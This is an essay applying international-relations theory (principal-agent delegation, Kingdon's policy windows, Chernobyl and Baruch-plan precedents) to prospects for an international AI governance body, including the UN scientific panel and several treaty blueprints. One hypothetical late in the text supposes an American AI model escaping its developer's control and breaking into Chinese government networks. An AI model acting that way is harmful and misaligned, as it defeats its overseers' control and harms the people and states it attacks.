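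Brexit was a harder test. In 2018 Moravcsik expected Britain to leave the EU formally but in effect stay in its common market for goods. He was right that Britain would bargain from a weak position, but Britain left both the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020, with special arrangements for Northern Ireland. Hooghe and Marks claim to have predicted only the political tensions that made Brexit possible, not Brexit itself. Still, the outcome suggests that identity can at least occasionally override strong economic interests.

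Public involvement could help or hinder a central AI body. An agreement on how to test models would probably interest few voters. If foreign inspectors could enter an American company's data centres or delay its products, an opposition party could easily present this as foreign rule. But after a serious accident, voters might demand protection that no government could provide alone. By Moravcsik's reasoning, a specific demand from voters would be more likely than general unease to produce a real change in policy.

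Both reactions can occur at once, as they did over migration. Under public pressure, European governments cooperated more on guarding the EU's outer borders but refused to share refugees among themselves. American voters could similarly want strict checks on Chinese models and reject the same checks on American ones. In a full Senate, 34 opponents could block a treaty. In China, where no opposition party can campaign against a treaty, public opinion would constrain the leadership less directly.

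### Washington, Beijing and the choice to act alone

The state-interest view predicts that a central AI body will form only when the American and Chinese governments each prefer it to acting alone or making a smaller deal. A government that expects a lasting lead in AI has a good alternative, so it will either refuse to join or demand terms that the other cannot accept. Agreement is more likely if neither expects such a lead, or if both fear an accident or theft that they cannot prevent alone. Signatures from other countries would make little difference unless those countries controlled something that both powers needed.

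A central body could therefore be founded suddenly, after an accident or a change of leadership, or it might never be founded. If one power had a better alternative to the body than the other did, the rules would be closer to what that power wanted. Either government could also withdraw its support once acting alone looked better. On this view, until both governments prefer a central body to their alternatives, other states will create only forums, or organizations without authority over the leading developers. The state-interest prediction would be wrong if a body were founded without one of the two governments, and that government later joined because its own companies had adapted to the rules and lobbied for it to join.

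## Can secretariats enlarge their own organizations?

Neofunctionalists think an organization's staff can help to enlarge it (cultivated spillover), while intergovernmentalists doubt that governments need the staff's help. This disagreement matters in practice for AI because UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pressed for international oversight since 2023. If secretariats can enlarge their own organizations, the UN's modest AI bodies might gain authority without much enthusiasm from the US and Chinese governments.

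### Why states delegate and how they keep control

Political scientists usually study secretariats with the principal-agent model, which economists developed to study relationships like the one between shareholders and managers. Member states are the principals and the secretariat is their agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation in *Delegation under anarchy* as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can take back.

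Agency slack occurs when a secretariat's staff act independently in ways that member states do not want. They may do too little work (shirking) or move policy towards their own preferences (slippage). Slack differs from autonomy, which is the room for independent action that remains once states have set up their controls. Staff can use autonomy in ways states welcome. Staff with wide formal discretion can still have little autonomy in practice. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq chose which sites to visit, but the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

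States accept the risk of slack because an agent is useful. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, lists four functions: monitoring whether states keep their promises, filling in details that a treaty left open, writing technical rules with more credibility than a government with a stake in the outcome, and deciding which proposals come to a vote. These functions predict the powers of the European Commission and Court of Justice well, but almost completely fail to predict those of the European Parliament, which governments strengthened to make the Union look more democratic.

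States can limit a secretariat in advance with a narrow mandate or fixed procedures. They can also check on its staff regularly, or wait for someone to complain, and then cut the budget, replace the head, overrule a decision or rewrite the mandate. In the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, governments extended the European Court of Justice's role to asylum and immigration but let only the highest national courts refer cases to it. Lower courts had done much to build up European law by referring cases under Article 177, and governments did not give them that power in this sensitive area.

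Britain also tried and failed at Amsterdam to reduce the Court's existing powers. Changing the treaty required every government's consent, and Pollack calls such a change the "nuclear option", very effective but hard to use. So governments found it much easier to withhold new powers than to take back old ones.

### A spatial example

Suppose three states want an AI body to exercise oversight at levels 2, 5 and 9, where 0 means no oversight, and the secretariat wants 10. Each prefers levels closer to its own. The secretariat acts first, and the states can then overrule it.

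If the states must be unanimous to overrule the secretariat, it can choose 9. The states at 2 and 5 would like less, but the state at 9 has what it wants and will block any change. The secretariat cannot get 10, because all three states prefer 9 and would all vote to overrule it. If a majority can overrule the secretariat, the outcome returns to 5. The states at 2 and 5 both prefer 5 to anything higher, and from there no two states agree on a change.

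The result also depends on how hard a correction is and on whether the secretariat can act alone or only make proposals. The table assumes no oversight at the start.

| Variation | Highest level the secretariat can get | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A majority can overrule it, but taking part costs each state one point | 6 | The middle state would gain only one point by returning to 5 |
| It can only propose; a majority can adopt, but amending needs unanimity | 9 | The middle state prefers 9 to nothing, and cannot amend the proposal to 5 |
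| It can only propose; all three states must agree to adopt | Just under 4 | At 4 or above, the state at 2 does at least as well with no oversight |

A unanimity rule therefore makes it hard for member states to stop a secretariat that already has power to act, and equally hard for them to give permission to one that still needs it. As in the second row, the Commission gained influence after the Single European Act because ministers could adopt many of its proposals by majority but could amend them only unanimously.

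The example leaves out the possibility that a state withdraws. If the state at 2 had the leading AI developers and left because the secretariat had moved to 9, the strict rules would cover very little.

### Officials in European treaty negotiations

Many scholars credit officials such as Jean Monnet and Jacques Delors, the Commission's president from 1985, with bringing about Europe's major treaties. Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* (1999) argues that most of these scholars pick successful negotiations in which an official was active and assume the official caused the success. A proper test has to check whether a government did the same job, or could have.

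Moravcsik applied this test to five negotiations: the Treaty of Rome, the common farm policy, the European Monetary System, the Single European Act and Maastricht. The Commission had no vote and no formal control over the agenda in these talks, so any influence had to come from persuasion. Officials could start a discussion, suggest compromises or rally support inside member countries. This could help governments find a deal that was better for everyone, or shift the terms towards what the officials wanted.

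Moravcsik found their efforts generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". They made a distinctive contribution only to the Single European Act, where they helped governments reach a more efficient agreement. They did not impose their own preferences on how the gains were divided in any of the five cases.

Delors succeeded in that case partly through restraint. According to Pollack, he would have preferred a monetary union but chose the single market as the project most likely to win every government's approval. The Commission presented it as one package and won over multinational companies. Governments were still unsure which of several possible reforms they wanted, so a well-prepared proposal had more influence than usual.

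Moravcsik's explanation is that officials matter only when they have information or ideas that governments lack, which is a demanding condition. The study is good evidence against the idea that an energetic secretariat can talk governments into a treaty, but weaker evidence about what happens between treaties. Both Moravcsik and Pollack warn against applying the result to everyday decisions, where the Commission has formal powers. A secretariat might contribute little to the founding of a central AI body but a good deal to its later growth.

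### When existing staff design new organizations

Five negotiations in one organization cannot answer the question for other organizations. Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) draws on case studies and a sample of nearly 200 intergovernmental organizations. Johnson found that staff from existing organizations had helped design roughly two thirds of the organizations in the sample. Where staff took part, states' means of controlling the new organization, such as vetoes and power over its money, tended to be weaker.

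The staff of an existing organization may help create a new one that governments find harder to steer. They have this opportunity because diplomats often lack the time or knowledge to draft an organization's rules. The international system can grow this way without any one secretariat growing.

In a related article, *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen report that staff gain discretion over the design of new organizations even when they openly oppose what states want. The usual principal-agent reasoning predicts the opposite, since a principal should control an agent who disagrees more tightly. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that discretion helps states secure the cooperation of staff whose help they need.

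The statistical link has another possible explanation. States may invite outside staff to help mainly when they care less about controlling the result. If so, the weaker controls would reflect the subject matter more than the staff's influence. Governments would care a great deal about controlling a body that could inspect frontier AI developers, so Johnson's results are more relevant to an AI research fund or training programme than to an inspectorate.

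### The World Health Organization and SARS

During the SARS outbreak in 2003, the WHO went well beyond its formal powers, and it later received many of the powers it had assumed. SARS had appeared in southern China in November 2002. The international health regulations then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO was supposed to work from their official reports.

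WHO staff also used unofficial reports and issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. In April they advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and then to Beijing, Shanxi and Toronto. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general whose attempt to rein in the regional offices had failed, publicly criticized China for withholding information. Canada protested against the Toronto warning, which the WHO lifted within a week.

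At the WHO's assembly in May 2003, member states told the director-general to keep taking unofficial reports into account. In 2005 they adopted new regulations, which took effect in 2007 and cover any serious international health threat. The WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report, and can share information with other countries if that government refuses to cooperate. After consulting an expert committee, the director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects.

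This is one of the best cases for secretariat influence, but governments had already asked for a revision of the regulations in 1995, and the work was under way when SARS broke out. The WHO's conduct showed what the new powers might look like, and the epidemic made governments willing to complete the revision.

Most members also benefited from the warnings. The warnings hurt China and Canada, but the two had no chance of getting a majority to punish the WHO. In the spatial example, this corresponds to the secretariat moving to a level that the middle state liked. What was slippage for China was a useful exercise of autonomy for most governments.

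The new powers allowed the WHO secretariat to issue warnings, which most states wanted it to do, but gave it very little authority to compel states to act. Its emergency recommendations are not binding, and it cannot enter a country to investigate without permission. When it advised against travel restrictions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, many governments imposed them anyway.

### Expertise as a source of authority

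Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore think the principal-agent model misses much of what staff do. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) and the book *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that people defer to international bureaucracies because the bureaucracies seem to apply impartial rules and expert knowledge. Staff can influence governments without disobeying instructions, by deciding how to classify a problem.

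Their account of the International Monetary Fund explains how this can enlarge an organization. The Fund was meant to help countries that could not pay for their imports. Its economists developed models that traced these difficulties to government budgets and other domestic policies, so the Fund began to set conditions on those policies. When programmes failed, the staff often concluded that the Fund needed to intervene in more of the economy. Powerful members could have stopped this expansion, but governments largely accepted the expert diagnosis that led to it.

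The same reliance on rules can make an organization act against its own purpose. In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda warned headquarters about hidden weapons and plans for mass killing, and proposed to seize the weapons. Officials in New York refused. Barnett and Finnemore argue that UN staff treated the genocide that followed as a breakdown in a ceasefire because of the UN's rules on consent and impartiality, which they applied more strictly after the failed mission in Somalia.

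An AI body's expert staff could widen its mandate by defining a "serious incident" broadly. They could also become attached to a standard set of tests and keep certifying models that passed, even after researchers had found dangerous abilities the tests did not measure. Barnett and Finnemore explain persuasively how such habits form, but they chose cases with striking results, so their studies cannot show how often staff expertise overrides what states want.

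### The UN Secretary-General and AI

In June 2023 Guterres said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it", according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. He could appoint advisers, however, and in October he announced an advisory body in the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That December the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) proposed seven functions for international governance, including scanning for risks.

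The group's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a fund and a small AI office at the UN, among other measures. It did not recommend an agency. In remarks published by the UN, Guterres backed all the proposals and called them a blueprint.

States took up part of it. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 they agreed to create the panel and the dialogue, and then negotiated the terms for several months, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* recounts. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks. States adopted the resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

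The resolution contains many of the controls that principal-agent theory predicts:

- The panel and dialogue may not deal with military AI.
- The panel's 40 members summarize existing research in one annual report, which must be "non-prescriptive".
- The Secretary-General has to support both bodies within existing resources, with voluntary contributions on top.
- The Assembly appoints the panel's members, and may decide whether to continue the arrangement at a review in its session of 2027–28.

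States tightened some of these terms during the talks. The United Nations' June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final text requires it. The final text also bars UN employees from the panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

But the Secretary-General kept the right to draw up the list of members. The Inquirer reports that he chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the whole list in a single vote, by 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine, which supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, abstained. The United States voted against and called the panel and dialogue a "significant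 overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

It is uncertain how much of this would have happened without Guterres. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the panel as the direct product of a recommendation by Guterres's advisers. But other people were promoting similar ideas. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their own organization had proposed an international panel to the advisers. Stokel-Walker reports that Tony Oweke, then an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure both bodies. Governments at a British summit in November 2023 had already commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. The Secretary-General probably influenced the form and timing of the UN panel, but the idea was not as scarce as Moravcsik's condition requires.

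His latest initiative came at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, where he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

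States have not authorized that framework. The summit's organizers planned no negotiated outcome. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The summit issued a call to action, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes this as an appeal for investment in the Global South. Gill also presented the summit as building on recent declarations by governments, so here the secretariat was partly following states.

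Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline he set. After ten straw polls, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports growing concern that the post could fall vacant. The United States and China can each veto a candidate. A successor could also drop the proposal without a vote by the Assembly.

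### When companies hold the knowledge

The WHO could warn about SARS because doctors, journalists and laboratories in many countries had information to share. But much of the important information about frontier AI is held by a few companies. The UN panel can summarize published research and consult outside experts, but it has no right to see an unreleased model or a company's internal safety tests. The UN secretariat has almost no advantage in knowledge over the American government, which can order domestic companies to provide information.

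A secretariat has more to offer governments with little expertise of their own. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 computer incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. UN staff could influence what many of these governments ask for, and the General Assembly's voting rules would help. UN staff are likely to have the most room to expand their role in training, shared computing and the collection of incident reports, and the least room to gain authority over the leading developers.

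Relying on companies for information could also change what the staff want. Hawkins and colleagues note that outside groups may bypass the principals and try to influence an agent directly. If developers could withdraw their cooperation, a secretariat might avoid publishing findings that embarrassed them. In the spatial example, if the staff came to prefer level 1, under unanimity they could settle at 2, and the state that prefers 2 would block any attempt to raise it. Agency slack can therefore leave an organization weaker than most of its members intended.

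Inspectors with a legal right of access would be in a much stronger position. After a few years they might know more than any single government about how different companies' models behaved, and could use that knowledge to propose new rules or wider inspections. Governments that host the leading developers would foresee this when negotiating access, and might insist that their own national institutes do the testing and pass on only the results.

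## Do prepared plans decide what a crisis produces?

UN officials are drafting plans for international control of AI, and researchers, think tanks and campaigners have written blueprints of their own. A blueprint here means a detailed institutional plan or treaty text that exists before there is political support for it. Some of these authors expect governments to refuse for now and are writing for a crisis window, the limited time after a shock when governments will consider measures they had refused.

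### Kingdon's three streams

The usual argument for drafting plans before a crisis comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US government. In it, he asks why officials suddenly take up an idea they have ignored for years.

Kingdon argued that major change becomes likely when someone joins three largely independent "streams" during a brief opening, which he called a policy window. In the problem stream, officials come to see that something is wrong, perhaps because of a bad statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists spend years developing proposals and criticizing each other's, and the ones that survive tend to be workable and affordable. In the political stream, elections, new appointments and shifts in the public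 mood change what leaders will support.

The specialists often have a solution before they have a problem for it. Advocates of public transport in American cities, for example, presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution and later for energy shortages. When a window opens, officials need something to propose quickly, so they choose a plan that already exists.

Suppose, for illustration, that after an accident the chance that governments are still interested in a treaty halves every three months. Negotiators who need four months would have about a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time, while those who need eighteen months would have less than 2 per cent. But a prepared draft saves time only if the delay comes from writing the text, and it won't resolve a disagreement between governments over inspections, for example.

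Kingdon was also explaining what reaches the agenda of a single government. A treaty on frontier AI would need policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at the same time, and an event that opened one might not open the other.

### Two treaties within five months of Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The assistance convention took effect in February 1987.

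The IAEA had worked on the subject for more than twenty years. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, it circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967. At about the same time, its members gave up on a single agreement for everyone. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed preparing a convention. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the prevailing view was that this would take time, so the IAEA should first write advisory norms that negotiators might later use for a binding treaty. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985.

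The IAEA's Board called for treaty talks less than four weeks after Chernobyl. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both treaty texts by 15 August. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, most members thought the guidelines needed to be binding. The Soviet Union's failure to tell other countries promptly about the accident provided some of the impetus.

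Under the notification convention, a state must immediately notify the countries at risk if an accident at a reactor or another listed facility has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for safety there. It must say what happened, when and where, and then supply data that help those countries protect people, such as the quantity released and the weather conditions.

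The hardest question was whether to cover nuclear weapons. According to the meeting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the United States opposed this until the day before the talks ended. The chairman's compromise was a single sentence saying that states "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not list. Italy reserved its position. It wanted a broader duty to report any significant release, and objected that the state where the accident happened would judge whether the effects abroad were serious enough to report.

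Governments refused to go further than this. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that West European governments said they had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food, but that the Soviet Union would not consider compensating them. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, said the agency would also consider mandatory minimum safety standards. Five years later, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that compliance with safety standards was still voluntary. The United States and some other countries believed that making it mandatory would infringe national sovereignty. IAEA teams could review a reactor only if its government invited them, and had reviewed 15 per cent of the world's power reactors.

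A binding Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but its preamble, which appears in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), commits states to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards.

The guidelines almost certainly made the 1986 talks faster, but it is less clear that they determined what governments agreed to. The IAEA had also published reactor safety standards to help prevent accidents, but governments declined to make them binding. They seem to have chosen the existing texts that were least burdensome to them. Model assistance agreements had existed since 1967, yet the Three Mile Island accident did not lead to a convention. That accident did little harm outside the plant, whereas fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe.

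### The atomic plans of 1946

Forty years earlier, governments had a much more ambitious plan for nuclear energy but did not adopt it. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had alarmed people around the world, including many of the scientists who built the bomb. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it unanimously in January 1946, in its first resolution, and asked it for specific proposals on eliminating atomic weapons.

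The American plan was ready by March. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group that wrote most of it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the group's main scientific voice. The group concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic industries, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. It proposed that an international authority instead own or manage the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to plants making bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

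President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. Acheson thought this would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would remain. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

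This happened even though a plan existed and governments were willing to discuss it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own bomb programme, which Stalin had made a priority two weeks after Hiroshima. The United States would have kept its bombs until controls were in place, and would have permanently kept the knowledge of how to make them. A better draft might have dealt with the veto, but probably not with this imbalance. The 1986 agreement on early notification of nuclear accidents required far less of both countries.

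Stalin may never have meant to agree, in which case one could say there was no real window in 1946. But if a window counts as open only when the decisive governments are willing to accept the plan, their willingness explains most of the result, and Kingdon's model becomes less useful for forecasting.

### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House, a London think tank, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in March 2026. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, and that governments should prepare for one. They call this approach "second-best". Using published research and expert interviews, they compared three crises that had drawn different kinds of response:

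- The financial crisis of 2007–08, in which banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries intervened heavily, and governments later tightened the rules for banks.
- WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and demanded payment. It disrupted British hospitals. Companies and Britain's new cyber security centre exchanged information informally, and Britain later centralized its response to such attacks. Little changed internationally.
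- The COVID-19 pandemic, in which countries mostly improvised their own responses. In the authors' view, it produced little or no durable international machinery.

They attribute the differences to four factors. The first is framing, meaning whether people see an incident as a shared threat or an isolated failure. The second is whether someone has enough legitimate authority to decide quickly. The third is whether pathways for turning decisions into action, such as legal mandates and forums, already exist. The fourth is whether the main participants' incentives stay aligned long enough to keep them from undoing the reforms.

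Wilkinson and colleagues also found that crises mostly strengthen bodies that already exist. Their clearest example is the Financial Stability Forum. The G7 governments set it up in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could exchange information. In April 2008 it gave the G7 a list of proposed reforms. A year later the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate and a fuller organization. Its membership grew from 12 countries and territories to 24, plus the European Commission.

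The Board coordinates financial rules and monitors whether members carry them out, but its charter creates no legal obligations. Since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Banks above a certain score automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. The worldwide banking collapse made a discussion forum much more important, but national authorities enforce these requirements, and the Board has no authority over individual banks.

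If an AI crisis followed this pattern, governments would probably give more work to the network of testing institutes or the UN's scientific panel. *International AI Institutions* gives another reason to expect this, warning that proposals modelled on decades-old organizations may underestimate how much states now prefer to adapt existing bodies. This tendency has exceptions. The 1973 oil crisis led to a new International Energy Agency the following year, although its founders placed it within the OECD.

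### What three cases can prove

The three cases show that similar alarm can lead to very different results, but they are too few to show how often preparation helps. Four factors that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and three crises can illustrate at most three of them. All four factors were favourable in the financial crisis, so we cannot tell which ones mattered.

The list of factors also changes within the study. One passage attributes the success of the financial response to symmetric harm, existing capacity, clear knowledge of the causes and concentrated authority, while the conclusion lists five conditions, including technical innovations. A changing list makes it easier to find a condition that fits each result.

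"Existing pathways" is especially hard to judge independently of the outcome. In 2020 the WHO had a treaty, thousands of staff and the warning powers it had gained after SARS. The Financial Stability Forum had a small secretariat and no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless treat finance as having strong institutions and health as lacking adequate foundations. They may be right about how each body performed, but nobody could have predicted this from the bodies' formal powers. They also credit WannaCry with clarifying which cyberattacks are unacceptable, while noting that UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015.

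Chernobyl, which they mention but do not examine as a case, fits poorly with their expectation that results will be best when a crisis harms all major powers equally and nobody can easily blame one country. The accident harmed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, and neighbouring countries had good reason to blame Moscow. That blame helped to produce the notification convention, perhaps because Moscow had failed to warn them and a duty to warn was an obvious remedy.

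The 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan, would be another useful test. The cause was clear, a respected international agency already existed, and a treaty was ready to be amended. Switzerland proposed a specific amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. To test the Chatham House factors, researchers would need more cases like this one and would have to rate the preparations without knowing how each crisis ended.

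### Four blueprints for AI

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing treaties in modules. Governments would agree in advance on basic obligations, shared vocabulary and rules for checking compliance, then choose the parts that suited a particular crisis. Certain measures, such as reporting threats, could take effect if someone crossed an agreed red line, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon.

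Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. A US-led draft had been ready for years. Kigali is good evidence that a draft can sit unused until governments want it, but no sudden crisis came before it, and the United States and China had begun to cooperate on these gases in 2013. The amendment therefore fits the state-interest view at least as well as Kingdon's.

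The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Members would also track AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The institute acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist and that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

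Governments that sign a conditional treaty agree now to a restriction that will apply only if something happens later. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose audits for models above a computing threshold. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

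This lets governments sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but it may only postpone the argument. Suppose a government would lose 50 points from a pause and sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will ever meet the condition. Its expected loss from signing is 5 points, which it might accept in return for reassurance about its rivals worth 10 points. If the institutes later call for a pause, the expected loss rises to 50 points, and the government would have a strong reason to dispute their finding or leave the treaty.

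Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said at the UN on 26 September 2026 that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He said they might also need an institution to set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development.

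A framework convention sets out principles and creates a regular meeting of its members, who can add specific obligations later. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer that did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because of the framework, they already had a place to negotiate when the hole was reported. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, since more than thirty years of talks under a framework convention have produced commitments that Wilkinson and colleagues consider inadequate.

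| Blueprint | Trigger | Members | Powers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular treaties (Chatham House) | A crisis or a crossed red line | Any willing states, with response teams starting among allies | Whichever modules fit the crisis | A recommendation without a treaty text |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | None, since limits apply once the agreement is in force | A coalition led by the United States and China | Bans on large training runs, chip tracking, limits on research | A full draft agreement |
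| Conditional treaty | A computing threshold for audits, and a finding of unacceptable risk for a pause | States that join, working through their AI safety institutes | Audits and pauses | An outline in a research paper |
| Singapore's framework convention | None | Potentially all UN members | Open to negotiation, perhaps including technical standards | An idea for states to explore |

The proposal with the most complete text would also require the most from the United States and China, and the one backed by a government has not been drafted. If governments behaved as they did after Chernobyl, they would probably look for something less demanding than the first three proposals, such as a duty to warn other countries about serious AI incidents. The nearest counterpart to the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 would be a detailed reporting procedure that states could follow voluntarily at first.

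### The wrong crisis, interested drafters and rivalry

Drafters tend to prepare for the crisis they have in mind. An agreement that limits training runs would offer little help if thousands of copies of an existing model caused a financial panic. Even a plan that once worked can go out of date. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* quotes the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, as saying ten days after Fukushima that the emergency framework built after Chernobyl "reflects the realities of the 1980s, not of the 21st century". Modules reduce this problem, but governments still have to negotiate any open module during the emergency.

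A plan can also succeed because it was ready, even if it serves the people who wrote it better than it solves the problem. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. In 1946, Soviet officials could reasonably see the American plan as a way of preserving the American lead. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over the new financial rules after the 2007–08 crisis, although the crisis had hurt them too.

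AI companies would be well placed to influence an emergency agreement, because they know the most about the systems and can afford to keep drafts up to date. They might propose tests that they already pass or security rules that smaller competitors could not afford. If drafts were debated publicly before the crisis, rather than kept in a ministry's files, other governments and independent experts would have time to find such provisions.

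Some campaigners object to relying on a crisis. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Preparing for a crisis does not rule out acting earlier, which Wilkinson and colleagues would also prefer. But a plan that depends on surviving a serious loss of control will fail if the first one is irreversible.

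A shock can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 alarmed Americans, and within a year Congress and the president had created NASA and increased spending on science and missiles. Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme. Both events showed what a technology could do for the country that had it, whereas Chernobyl mainly showed a danger that no government wanted, including the Soviet government.

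An AI crisis could easily encourage both cooperation and rivalry. If an American model escaped its developer's control and broke into Chinese government networks, Beijing might conclude that both countries needed protection from such accidents. It might also conclude that the United States had a powerful new weapon and that China needed one too.

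## Did Europe advance by spillover or by crisis?

Jean Monnet, who devised the Coal and Steel Community, wrote in his memoirs that he had always believed Europe "would be built through crises". He also expected integration in one industry to change much else, and neofunctionalists took inspiration from him. Crisis and spillover are hard to separate in European history because several of the largest transfers of authority followed both a shock and a problem left over from earlier integration. Four episodes allow at least a partial test: the founding of the Community in 1950–51, the euro crisis, the migration crisis of 2015 and the recovery fund of 2020.

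### Monnet's plan and the German question

In the spring of 1950 the Allies still limited West German steel production, and the West Germans had asked to raise it from 11 to 14 million tonnes a year. Monnet (1950), in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)*, predicted that France would refuse, the United States would insist, and France would give in. French companies could not match the price of German steel, so he expected them to demand protection and the pre-war cartels to return. He thought a conference in London the following week would start this process.

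His answer was to act on "one limited but decisive point". France and West Germany would place their coal and steel under a High Authority whose decisions bound both governments, and other countries could join. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan on 9 May. In his declaration, which Piodi (2010) reprints in *From the Schuman Declaration to the birth of the ECSC*, he called it a first step towards a European federation.

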